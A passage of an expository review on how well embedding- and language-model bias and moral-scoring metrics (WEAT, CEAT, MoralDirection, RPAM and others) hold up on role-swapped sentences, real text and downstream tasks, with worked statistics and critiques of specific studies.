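An encoder can score agents only if its vectors distinguish the agent from the patient. One that averages word vectors cannot do this, because "The boy hurt the girl" and "The girl hurt the boy" contain the same five words and so have the same average and the same score on any scale. The averaging version of the Universal Sentence Encoder also includes pairs of neighbouring words, but this helps only a little. Three of the four pairs in each sentence (*the boy*, *hurt the* and *the girl*) are the same, and only *boy hurt* and *girl hurt* differ.

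Models that take word order into account can also be weak at distinguishing who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a reversed version ("The author saved the lawyer") and a passive version that kept the original meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer"). In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive one was. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the passive sentence closer. The added words *was* and *by* may account for some of the passive sentence's distance in the models, but a reader barely notices them, while the reversal changes who saved whom.

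None of the four models had further training to produce good sentence vectors, and newer encoders may do better. Zhang and McCoy trained simple classifiers to identify the subject and the object from a sentence's vector, and these were highly accurate for all the models in their study, including the three embedding models. The two findings are compatible because a classifier can detect a difference that is too small to change the overall cosine much. However, every sentence in Zhang and McCoy's test was active, so the subject always came first and the classifiers could have relied on position alone. Denning and colleagues also trained classifiers, but used twelve sentence structures in which the agent could come first or last. They found little evidence of the roles in the models' vectors, although some of BERT's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, tracked the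 roles.

Before comparing agents, a researcher should check that the encoder can distinguish a sentence from the same sentence with the roles swapped. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides test sentences for this. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what, swaps two of the graph's elements, and generates a new sentence. For example, it turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". An encoder should place this new sentence further from the original than it places the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent." The collection has about 2,000 role swaps. Two annotators checked 200 of the program's sentences, including some with other kinds of edits, and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them.

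If the encoder passes this check, reversal becomes a useful moral test. Both sentences have the same words and the same length, so differences such as name frequency largely cancel out. But reversal changes the patient as well as the agent. If each role adds its own amount to the score, then

score(A hurts B) − score(B hurts A) = (agent effect of A − agent effect of B) − (patient effect of A − patient effect of B)

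A lower score for "The boy hurt the girl" than for "The girl hurt the boy" could mean that hurting is scored as worse when a boy does it or when a girl is harmed. To separate these explanations, the researcher can compare the two agents with the same patient, as in "The boy hurt the neighbour" and "The girl hurt the neighbour", and then compare the two patients with the same agent.

### A fairness score for whole sentences

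Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, scored sentences that contain both an agent and a patient, such as "The shopkeeper assisted the customer" and "The prisoner murdered the inmate". The earlier FairVec was mainly a score for single verbs. The new metric adds up five differences between sentence vectors:

| Component | Fair end | Unfair end |
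|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | it was very responsible | it was very irresponsible |
| Emotion | it was joyous | it was sad |
| Public benefit | it was beneficial to society | it was not beneficial to society |
| Personal benefit | it was beneficial | it was harmful |
| Consequence | was free to and rewarded | was sent to prison and punished |

A sentence counts as fair if its cosine similarity with the sum is above zero. Three men wrote the 200 test sentences, and three other volunteers, two women and a man, labelled each one fair or unfair. Their labels all matched the intended ones, 100 fair and 100 unfair, so the set contains only clear cases.

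With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the metric classified 73 of the fair sentences and 90 of the unfair ones correctly, for an F1 of 79.8. With Sentence-BERT, it classified 95 and 99 correctly, for an F1 of 96.9. Izzidien and colleagues also trained a classifier on the five components separately. Its F1 was 86.2 with the first encoder and 100 with the second, but the test set had fewer than 30 sentences.

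These results do not show that the metric responds to the agent. The study reports no comparison in which different agents do the same thing or in which agent and patient are swapped. The fair and unfair sentences differ in their verbs, such as *assisted* and *murdered*, so a program that used only the verbs could also have scored well. The results for the Universal Sentence Encoder come from its averaging version, which would give "The inmate murdered the prisoner" nearly the same score if the two nouns were swapped.

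Izzidien and colleagues argue that the metric captures more than sentiment. The sentiment program VADER rated "The jury convicted the innocent" as positive, apparently because of the word *innocent*, while the fairness metric correctly scored it −0.17. But *convicted* is an unpleasant word, which alone could explain the low score. A stricter test would compare this sentence with "The jury convicted the murderer". Only the patient changes, and the second act is fair even though *murderer* is a more unpleasant word than *innocent*.

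### Pronouns and gender in language models' verdicts

The study that varies the subject of the sentence most systematically tests chatbots' verdicts, not embeddings. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, March 2026) starts with 550 first-person sentences about what someone deserves, half labelled fair and half unfair. For example, "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" is labelled fair, and "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible" is labelled unfair. The study rewrites each sentence with other pronouns, with names, and with phrases such as "as a woman" or "as a non-binary person", which makes 27 versions of each and 14,850 sentences in total. Nine language models, all since superseded, rated each sentence 1 for fair or 0 for unfair.

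The detailed results are for Grok 4 Fast, the most accurate of the nine:

- **Person:** The model called sentences about *you* fair 7.0 percentage points less often than first-person sentences. Third-person sentences were 5.3 points above the first-person ones.
- **Number:** Plural sentences were 3.1 points below singular ones.
- **Gender:** Sentences about non-binary people were 24.2 points above those about men and women. Sentences about men were 20.1 points below the rest.

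In every model, sentences about men were less likely to count as fair than sentences about women, by 2.4 to 14.0 points. Only in LLaMA 70B were plural sentences more likely to count as fair than singular ones.

Part of the gender effect may come from wording. The sentences about men and women include plain versions with *he*, *she* or a name, but the non-binary ones always need an added phrase, as in "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". Comparing "as a man" with "as a non-binary person" in otherwise identical sentences would avoid this.

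These gaps are averaged over fair and unfair sentences, but the gap for each kind can also be calculated from the paper's figures. Because half the sentences are fair, adding the change in accuracy to the change in the share of "fair" verdicts gives the change for the fair sentences, and subtracting it gives the change for the unfair ones. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Model and change | Accuracy | "Fair" verdicts, all sentences | "Fair" verdicts, fair sentences | "Fair" verdicts, unfair sentences |
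|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, singular to plural | −2.7 | −3.1 | −5.8 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4 Fast, first to second person | −3.1 | −7.0 | −10.1 | −3.9 |
| LLaMA 3B, second to third person | +4.4 | +36.3 | +40.7 | +31.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, non-binary people to women | +4.6 | −5.2 | −0.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, non-binary people to men | +4.4 | −9.8 | −5.4 | −14.2 |

GPT-4o mini was more lenient towards non-binary people mainly when the claim was unfair. This could be a double standard, but it could also arise because the model called nearly all the fair sentences fair whoever the subject was, which left little room for a gap there. The flattening of cosines can produce a similar interaction in embeddings.

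These percentages don't apply to embeddings, because an encoder doesn't output verdicts and a chatbot's answers also depend on its later training. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that non-binary subjects do well because texts about them often discuss equality and inclusion. If so, an encoder could show a similar gap because of the associations of the phrase "as a non-binary person" itself. Scoring that phrase in neutral sentences would test this.

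An embedding study could reuse the 14,850 sentences, which have independent labels and differ from one another in controlled ways. Anyone planning such a study could also learn from how hard the sentences were to make. The researchers first had a language model rewrite them, but found errors and corrected the main versions by hand. Changing the pronoun sometimes made it unclear who was meant, as when a man deserves payment from his patient "because he keeps him healthy and safe". The researchers therefore replaced some pronouns with a name.

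### Occupations, species and machines

Few embedding studies seem to compare the same moral acts across agents of different races, occupations or species, or between humans and machines. Researchers already have most of the material for such a study. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has names that suggest race, and Zhang and McCoy's sentences have occupations in both roles, though their verbs were not chosen for moral contrast.

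In an experiment reported in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people judged either a human assistant or a chatbot after an immoral or morally neutral act. The immoral act made participants see both agents as more capable of wrongdoing, especially the chatbot. It also made them see both as less capable of doing good and less deserving of moral concern, with a larger drop for the human, perhaps because people credit a chatbot with less to begin with. Averaging over the two acts would have hidden these differences. An embedding test could copy this design by scoring "The chatbot deceived the customer" and "The clerk deceived the customer", with "greeted the customer" as the neutral act.

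When agents differ this much, the gap between their scores can vary with the act for reasons other than a double standard. "The surgeon cut the man" should score higher than "The burglar cut the man", because readers infer from the noun what kind of cutting it was. The gap would shrink for "greeted the man", producing an interaction between agent and act without any prejudice. When the agents are different species, some sentences also make little sense. A dog can bite a neighbour but not slander one, so a low score for "The dog slandered the neighbour" might reflect only the sentence's oddness. Researchers would have to restrict the test to acts that every agent on the list can perform, and ask people beforehand whether each act means the same thing whoever does it.

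## Whether rankings hold on real text

Most of the scores described so far come from sentences that researchers wrote for a test, but search engines and job-matching systems embed text that people write for their own purposes. The question is whether a score ranks actions, groups or models in the same order on both kinds of text. The scores may be larger or smaller on real text without changing the answer. The order matters because researchers rely on it when they call one model less biased than another.

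### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its rank. With n items and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here is an example with invented ranks:

| Action | Rank on constructed sentences | Rank on real text | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Thank | 2 | 1 | 1 |
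| Borrow | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lie | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Steal | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Five items have 120 possible orders, and 8 of them agree with the first ranking at least this well, so the correlation could still be due to chance.

A test set of extreme cases makes agreement look better than it is. Suppose a researcher picks five clearly good actions and five clearly bad ones. The good actions all score above the bad ones on both constructed sentences and real text, but on real text the order within each half is random. The rank correlation between the two will still average 0.76. Even if real text exactly reversed the order within each half, it would be 0.52. A high correlation may therefore show only that the score separates clearly good actions from clearly bad ones.

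MoralDirection's published examples fit this pattern. Schramowski and colleagues print its scores for 26 phrases next to the students' answers. The rank correlation calculated from these figures is 0.83 for all 26 phrases, 0.59 for the 16 with negative moral scores, and −0.32 for the 10 with positive scores. Ten phrases is a small sample, and many of the printed scores are tied, but these results give no evidence that the method can rank approved actions. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that scores within the two groups are hard to predict.

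Lists of top-scoring real sentences call for the same caution. In *Bias Score*, Azzalini, Dolci and Tanelli added up the gender associations of the words in each of more than 600,000 human-written sentences. Football players scoring touchdowns came out as the most male, and a beauty pageant as the most female. This suggests the score works at the two ends of the list, but it is little evidence about the sentences in between.

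We should also expect some disagreement from wording alone. In *BiAxisBias*, 17.1% of individual outcomes changed at least once across five equivalent wordings. But even under the least stable wording, only 4 of 28 pairs of models (14.3%) swapped places. Real text is unlikely to agree with a template much better than templates agree with each other, so a study should report both levels of agreement.

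### Drawing test sentences from Reddit

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced templates with sentences from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test, or CEAT, uses the word lists from WEAT and works as follows:

1. Collect sentences that contain each word on the lists.
2. Run them through the model and keep the vector of the listed word in each sentence.
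3. Pick one vector at random for every word and compute the WEAT effect size.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.
5. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes with a random-effects model.

Random-effects models come from meta-analysis, where researchers pool studies that they don't expect to share a single true effect. The combined effect is a weighted average of the effect sizes dᵢ:

combined effect = sum of vᵢdᵢ / sum of vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1/(Vᵢ + σ²)

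Here Vᵢ is the uncertainty within draw i and σ² is the variance between draws. Guo and Caliskan set Vᵢ to the variance of the words' associations, which tends to be tiny because associations are differences between cosines (it is 0.004 in the four-word illustration of WEAT). When the draws differ a lot, σ² is much larger than Vᵢ, and the result is close to a plain average.

The draws differ a lot. Guo and Caliskan found the widest spread in GPT-2, followed by GPT, BERT and ELMo. They don't report standard deviations, but some can be estimated from their results. In a run with 1,000 draws, GPT-2's combined effect on a test of Black women's and white men's names was 0.05, with a p-value of 0.06. An average with that p-value lies about 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.03. Multiplying by √1,000 gives a standard deviation between draws of roughly 0.8 to 1.0. One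 draw could easily give an effect of 0.9 and the next −0.8, so a researcher with only one draw could report a large bias in either direction. For one of ELMo's tests, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6.

Guo and Caliskan therefore treat each earlier template result, such as those in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, as a single draw from a wide distribution. This seems fair, though templates are hardly a random sample of what people write.

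The p-values are less informative than the spread. With 10,000 draws, most p-values are below 10⁻³⁰, even for an effect of 0.07. But the researcher chooses the number of draws, and every draw reuses the same names and attribute words. A tiny p-value means that the average effect over contexts is not exactly zero for these lists, and other names might give a different result.

Even the averages depend on which sentences are used. The paper reports two runs of each of its 14 tests on four models, one with sentences drawn at random and one with the same sentences for every model. In 8 of the 56 combinations of test and model, the two results have opposite signs. BERT's association of men's names with careers was 0.92 in one run and 0.41 in the other.

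### The same models on templates and on comments

Three of the models also have scores on SEAT, the template test by May and colleagues, so their rankings on real text and template sentences can be compared.

| Test | Text | ELMo | BERT | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | Templates | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Flowers, insects: pleasantness | Reddit | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
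| European American, African American names: pleasantness | Templates | −0.38 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| European American, African American names: pleasantness | Reddit | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 |
| Male, female names: career | Templates | −0.38 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Male, female names: career | Reddit | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

On both social tests, the three models' ranking on Reddit comments is the reverse of their ranking on templates. ELMo scores lowest on templates and highest on Reddit comments.

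However, SEAT and CEAT differ in more than their text, because SEAT uses one vector for the whole sentence and CEAT uses the vector of the listed word. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* also took word vectors, but from templates, and comparing its results with CEAT's also suggests that the ranking changes on real text. In its intersectional tests, which concern groups defined by race and gender together, ELMo showed a significant positive effect in 10% of tests and the smaller version of BERT in 71%. On Reddit, ELMo had a larger effect than BERT on all four of CEAT's intersectional tests. Those tests use other stereotypes, so this comparison also changes more than the text. A clean comparison would keep the model, the word lists and the type of vector fixed and change only the sentences.

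GPT-2 ranks as the least biased model on Reddit, but its effect is only 0.14 for flowers and insects and −0.27 for instruments and weapons. The negative value would mean that Reddit users prefer weapons to instruments, which is hard to believe. Guo and Caliskan suggest that GPT-2 scores low because its vectors depend so strongly on context. Anisotropy, which natural sentences do not correct, is at least as likely a reason, since Ono and colleagues restored the normal association in GPT-2 by whitening.

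### Templates against Wikipedia sentences

*Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) makes a more direct comparison, using word probabilities. It turns Wikipedia sentences about occupations into prompts, such as "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where", and compares them with 17 templates like "The silversmith said that". For four sizes of GPT-2, it uses relative entropy to measure how much the probabilities of *he* and *she* as the next word differ.

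| Version of GPT-2 | Wikipedia prompts | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 0.038 | 0.187 |
| Small | 0.056 | 0.174 |
| Medium | 0.043 | 0.141 |
| Large | 0.041 | 0.191 |

Templates show three to five times as much bias as real text. They also rank the models differently, with a rank correlation of −0.6 between the columns. Four models with such similar scores are not enough to show that the order reverses, but these results give no evidence that it holds.

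Alnegheimish and colleagues argue that templates provide too little context, so the model's pronoun predictions reflect its general preference for *he* rather than the occupation. When they replaced the occupation with *person*, between 56% and 77% of the gap between *he* and *she* remained. This is good evidence that the templates measure something other than occupational stereotypes. But the Wikipedia prompts have the same weakness. In those prompts, the same replacement left 47% of the gap in the distilled model and all of it in the medium model, and it widened the gap in the large model.

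The average gap depended heavily on the template. It was 0.006 for "The [occupation] wanted that" and 0.266 for "The [occupation] drove because". The Wikipedia prompts are not quite natural either, because the researchers shortened them, replaced words that revealed the occupation and added a word like *where*. They are also definitions, and about four times as long as the templates. The study therefore can't show whether bias shrinks because the text is real or because it is long and encyclopaedic.

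Established tests also rank models differently. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked a set of language models with several widely used methods and got clearly different orders.

### Moral scores for film subtitles

Hämmerl and colleagues ran the most informative test of moral scores on real text by applying MoralDirection to film subtitles. Subtitles suit the method fairly well because they are short and often about how people treat each other. The researchers compared German–English and Czech–English pairs. A sentence and its translation should have similar scores, so a large difference indicates either a cultural difference or a mistake.

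At first, most of the largest differences came from bad translations, which the researchers filtered out with an automatic quality score. They then read the 500 pairs with the largest remaining differences for each combination of models. Most of these differences looked like mistakes. The table shows some of them with their scores, which normally run from −1 to 1.

| English version | Original | Original: single-language model | Original: multilingual model | English: single-language model | English: multilingual model |
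|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pure poison." | "Pures Gift." (German) | −0.61 | 0.65 | −0.71 | −0.69 |
| "You're a murderer!" | "Jste vrah!" (Czech) | −0.97 | 0.38 | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| "I'll strangle you!" | "Ich erwürg dich!" (German) | −0.41 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.62 |
| "You poisoned us." | "Otrávils nás." (Czech) | 0.37 | −0.62 | −0.82 | −0.63 |
| "Traitors like you!" | "Verräter wie Sie!" (German) | −0.56 | −0.39 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

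Ambiguous words may explain several errors. The multilingual model probably confuses the German *Gift*, which means poison, with the English word. In "Traitors like you!", the words *like you* are probably mistaken for affection. The Czech *vrah*, a murderer, resembles the Russian word for a doctor. Other errors are unexplained. For example, the multilingual model gave high scores to every Czech sentence that mentioned a crowbar.

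The researchers read only the worst cases, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. Scores in the two languages correlated strongly over the whole German–English collection. This shows that the scores are consistent, but not that they are accurate, because nobody rated the subtitles. A sentence that both models misjudge in the same way would count as a success.

### Why negation is hard

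A moral direction would struggle with negation because *not* has to raise some scores and lower others. If *steal* scored −0.6 and *help* scored 0.5 (invented numbers), *not* would have to add 1.2 to the first score and subtract 1.0 from the second to reverse both. A word that contributes the same amount to every sentence can't do this. The encoder has to change the contribution of *not* according to the verb, and the moral direction has to capture that change. MoralDirection's 64 verbs all appear in questions without a negation, so the way the direction is constructed doesn't ensure that it will.

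The problem became obvious when Hämmerl and colleagues scored the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey that asks people how far they agree with moral statements. They removed *not* or *never* from two statements and *a lack of* from two others, then reversed the scores. For example, "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "It can be right to kill a human being". Other statements needed rewording because they condemned something in unpleasant words, which lowered the score even though most people would agree with the condemnation.

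Even after these repairs, the scores matched no country's average answers. The questionnaire also includes "It is better to do good than to do bad", to catch people who aren't paying attention. The models' scores for it ranged from −0.55 to slightly above zero.

### Edited pairs from the ETHICS dataset

MoralDirection did much better on 966 sentence pairs from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. In each pair, a small edit turns an acceptable act into an unacceptable one or the reverse. For example, "I shot a gun at a paper target 100 feet away" is paired with a version in which the target is a person. In another pair, someone hides either because of a game of hide-and-seek or "because she was mad I had cheated on her". Schramowski and colleagues report that the sentence describing the acceptable act had the higher score in 813 of the pairs (84.16%). Guessing would get half right, and the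 margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the result.

These pairs lie somewhere between templates and real text. People wrote the sentences, which are longer and more specific than "Should I steal?", and many depend on a reason or a circumstance. But they wrote them for the dataset, and the edit leaves most of the words unchanged. As in a minimal pair, the shared words' effect on the score largely cancels out, which doesn't happen in real text because its sentences don't come in matched pairs.

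Accuracy on the pairs also doesn't measure whether sentences from different pairs are ranked correctly. Suppose, in an invented example, that the acceptable and unacceptable sentences score 0.6 and 0.5 in one pair, and −0.3 and −0.4 in another. Both pairs count as correct, yet the unacceptable act in the first pair ranks far above the acceptable act in the second. The 1,932 sentences could therefore be ranked poorly overall despite the 84% accuracy. Valence could also account for part of the success, since *mad* and *cheated* are unpleasant words.

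Newer models can do better on such pairs, but their results depend on the wording around the sentences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested five reward models on everyday moral judgements from ETHICS. With an instruction that fitted the task, the models scored the acceptable sentence higher in 96% to nearly 100% of the proper pairs in the normal test set. When the same sentences appeared as answers to a fixed yes-or-no question, the models did so in 39% to 89% of pairs.

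### Tweets with moral labels

Real tweets are a harder test than edited pairs. *Morality is Non-Binary* used 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including the 2016 American election, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. Between three and eight people had labelled each tweet with any of five virtues and five vices from Moral Foundations Theory. The study compared an off-the-shelf sentence encoder with two retrained versions, one trained on the tweets with their labels and one on the tweets alone.

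| Encoder | Average cosine between care tweets | Average cosine between care and harm tweets | Purity of ten word clusters | Classifier score (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 39.4 |
| Retrained without labels | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 36.2 |
| Retrained with labels | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 56.7 |

The cosines are for tweets left out of the retraining data. Purity measures the extent to which each cluster of words from a moral dictionary belongs to a single virtue or vice. The last column shows how well a simple classifier could identify the labels from the vectors, scored out of 100.

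The original vectors contained some moral information, although only training with human labels produced visible clusters for the separate virtues and vices. Care tweets were closer to tweets about other virtues than to tweets about vices, and the dictionary words grouped best into two clusters, which the study links to the split between Dos and Don'ts. The broad difference between good and bad seems to carry over to real text much better than finer distinctions do.

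Labeled real text has a problem that templates avoid, because its moral content is correlated with its subject matter. After training with labels, tweets about care and purity had a fairly high cosine of 0.50. The researchers traced this partly to the word *god*, which was common in both, especially in messages about hurricane relief. Tweets about betrayal and subversion shared *Obama* and *protest*. The trained encoder may have learned some American politics along with the moral categories. The test tweets covered the same seven subjects, so they could not reveal this. On the dictionary words, which could reveal it, the trained encoder's advantage over the original was smaller.

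### Real biographies in a hiring audit

Yadav's autumn 2026 audit is the most careful recent attempt to measure social bias in embeddings of real text. For each of 28 professions, it averages the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every man's biography and every woman's. It treats a lower average as more bias, on the reasoning that a fair model should place biographies of men and women in the same job close together.

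The largest profession has about 290 million such pairs. An early version of the analysis treated them all as independent, and a difference of 0.0046 between two models came out with a p-value near zero. But each biography occurs in thousands of pairs. Yadav corrected the error in two ways. To compare models, the audit now treats each profession as one observation. To estimate the margin of error for a profession, it resamples biographies instead of pairs. This is cheap because, for vectors of length 1,

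average cosine between men and women = m̄ · f̄

where m̄ and f̄ are the average vectors of the men's and women's biographies.

The audit covers six models, five of them from the E5 family. The table compares the two kinds of fine-tuning (further training) on the same base model.

| Model | Average cosine | Change from base (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | – |
| Trained to sort relevant from irrelevant pairs | 0.764 | −0.012 (−0.028 to 0.002) |
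| Trained to imitate another model's output | 0.599 | −0.177 (−0.187 to −0.167) |

Knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, lowered the average in all 28 professions. Yadav concludes that the fine-tuning method affects bias and advises against distillation when low bias is a goal.

That conclusion is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. When Yadav repeated the analysis after subtracting the average vector and after removing the strongest directions of variation, the difference became unstable and in some cases changed sign. The paper therefore does not treat the biographies alone as conclusive.

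The measure lacks a baseline. If distillation spreads all biographies further apart, the cosine between men and women falls even if gender plays no part. A better measure would subtract it from the average cosine within each gender:

(|m̄|² + |f̄|²)/2 − m̄ · f̄ = |m̄ − f̄|²/2

As a made-up example, suppose distillation lowers the cosine between men and women from 0.78 to 0.60 and the cosine within each gender from 0.79 to 0.61. The gap between the two cosines would stay at 0.01, but Yadav's score would show a large increase in bias.

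Yadav uses StereoSet as a second, supporting test. It contains short sentences that crowd workers wrote in stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions, and Yadav checks which version lies closer to its context. Both distilled models leaned significantly towards the stereotype for professions, which is consistent with the results on the biographies.

The biographies and StereoSet agree less when all five E5 models are ranked. Their rank correlation, calculated from the audit's tables, is 0.5 for professions. A random order would agree at least that well in 27 of 120 cases. For gender, which is what the biographies measure, the correlation is 0.1. In an exploratory run without significance tests, one model trained on occupational data scored best on StereoSet and worst on the biographies. Yadav has not yet repeated that run with the corrected method.

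## Whether scores predict behaviour, and how to validate them

Even a score that gives the same ranking on real text may not predict how an application that uses the vectors will behave. A classifier built on embeddings also learns from labelled examples, so it can learn a bias that WEAT misses or make no use of an association that WEAT detects. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT. They knew of no study that had checked whether lowering such a score makes an application fairer.

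### Changing the vectors on purpose

To check this, they trained hundreds of models on vectors from word2vec and from fastText, a similar program that also learns vectors for parts of words. One task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may wrongly link *she* to the nurse, but correctly link *he* to the farmer when the pronoun is changed. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where a system is biased if it works better for abuse aimed at one group than at another. They tested coreference only in English, because Spanish grammar often reveals the answer.

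For each system, the researchers compared groups on precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). They then made the vectors more or less biased, either by removing sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text or by moving the finished vectors of words like *she* and *housekeeper* closer together or further apart. After these changes, they recomputed WEAT and retrained the system.

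WEAT scores correlated positively with application bias only for coreference with word2vec, and that correlation was moderate. FastText showed no significant correlation on the same task. The hate speech tests showed no overall relationship in English, and none in Spanish for bias against women or migrants.

The recall results on English tweets are especially damaging for WEAT. The correlation between the WEAT score and the gap in recall between groups was moderately positive when the researchers moved the finished vectors and moderately negative when they changed the training text. A lower WEAT score could therefore go with a smaller or a larger gap, depending on how they had lowered it.

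Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise developers to test the application itself and use WEAT only to describe bias in human texts. The advice is sound, but the paper's title is slightly too strong, since one of the tasks did show a correlation. The Spanish results are also less certain because they rest on fewer data points. The existing Spanish translation of the word lists needed repair too, because nearly all its nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, which could distort a comparison with male and female words.

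### When the score and the task use the same words

Another explanation for the weak correlations is that WEAT and the tasks measured different biases. The WEAT word lists covered careers, maths and science, whereas the coreference dataset, WinoBias, covers occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore took their WEAT words from each task's data and repeated the analysis with 45 sets of vectors (*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*).

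The table gives the rank correlations between WEAT and the gender gap in F1. Some WinoBias sentences contain grammatical cues to the right answer.

| Vectors | Words used for WEAT | Coreference, no cues | Coreference, with cues | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | From the task | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| word2vec | Career and family lists | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| fastText | From the task | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
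| fastText | Career and family lists | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

With matching words, WEAT predicts bias in coreference very well, but it still fails for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that it fails because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a classifier has to use much more than the associations of single words. In coreference, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures.

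The high correlations show that moving *physician* towards *he* changes how a system reads sentences about physicians. They are weaker evidence that WEAT could rank models that different companies trained separately, because the researchers changed the bias of the vectors using expanded versions of the same word lists that they then used for WEAT. An F1 gap of about 0.1 also remained when the WEAT score was zero, so a developer who relied on WEAT could declare a biased system fair.

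*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same dependence on matching data for another bias measure. Earlier work had reported strong correlations between this measure and application bias when researchers computed both from the same dataset. The measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias when it was computed from WinoBias instead.

Later evidence is also mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some studies find weak links between a model's internal bias and its behaviour after further training, while others find stronger links when the model only receives a prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) applied the same measure to the original model and to its behaviour on a task, and found that bias can carry over. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing measures that were not designed to match.

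### RPAM: association as a share of probability

In July 2026, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, reported a new measure with "high predictive validity". The Relative Probability Association Metric uses a language model's predictions for the next word instead of cosine similarity. To score *vacation*, it gives the model the text "These words are associated: vacation and" and reads off how strongly the model predicts each word on a list, such as *love* or *death*. It then turns these prediction scores into shares that add up to 1:

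p(v, t) = e^(z(v, t)) / sum of e^(z(u, t)) over all listed words u

Here t is the word under test, v is a listed word and z is the model's prediction score. The pleasantness of t is its average share for the pleasant words minus its average for the unpleasant words. For a test with two target sets, RPAM replaces the cosines in the WEAT formula with these shares.

In an invented example, a model gives *love* a probability of 0.0002 and *death* 0.0001 after word A, and 0.010 and 0.009 after word B. The difference is ten times as large for B, but only because *love* and *death* are both more likely after B. As shares of their total, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33 for A and 0.53 and 0.47 for B, so A scores as more pleasant. In GPT-2, using shares raised the correlation with people's pleasantness ratings from −0.37 to 0.79 with one template and from 0.02 to 0.85 with another.

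The paper has three experiments, each on GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral 7B, all now old models. In the first, RPAM found all ten of the original WEAT associations in every model. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the paper included no pairs of lists for which one would expect no association, so a measure that always gave a positive number would also have found all ten.

The second experiment compared RPAM with human judgements and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.78 with ratings of single words. But the researchers had chosen their templates by testing different versions with GPT-2 on the same kinds of data, including the WEAT lists and the word-similarity ratings. The GPT-2 results therefore partly reflect how well they tuned the templates.

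The third experiment examined behaviour by comparing RPAM's scores with what the same model, or a version of it trained for the task, produced when asked to rate or classify the same texts.

| Model | Task | Items | RPAM and model output | Human ratings and model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Rate how pleasant a word is | 398 | 0.73 (rank correlation) | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 804 | 0.74 (F1) | 0.93 |
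| GPT-2, trained on film reviews | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 856 | 0.92 (F1) | 0.92 |

RPAM predicts these outputs, but human ratings predict them much better in two of the three tasks and equally well in the third. The score and the task also both concern valence, so the measure and the behaviour are again closely matched. None of the tasks involves a decision about a person or social group. Hodel and colleagues say they chose non-social material because it allows word-by-word comparisons, which is reasonable for checking a new measure. But the results do not show that RPAM can predict discrimination, and they provide little evidence about scores based on cosines.

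### Job postings and hiring advice

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, September 2026) pairs WEAT with a social decision. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 job postings with "agentic" language, such as *competitive* and *decisive*, and 20 with "communal" language, such as *collaborative* and *supportive*. They embedded the titles and the full descriptions with two embedding models. In all four combinations of text and model, agentic postings were closer to male words than communal postings were, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45.

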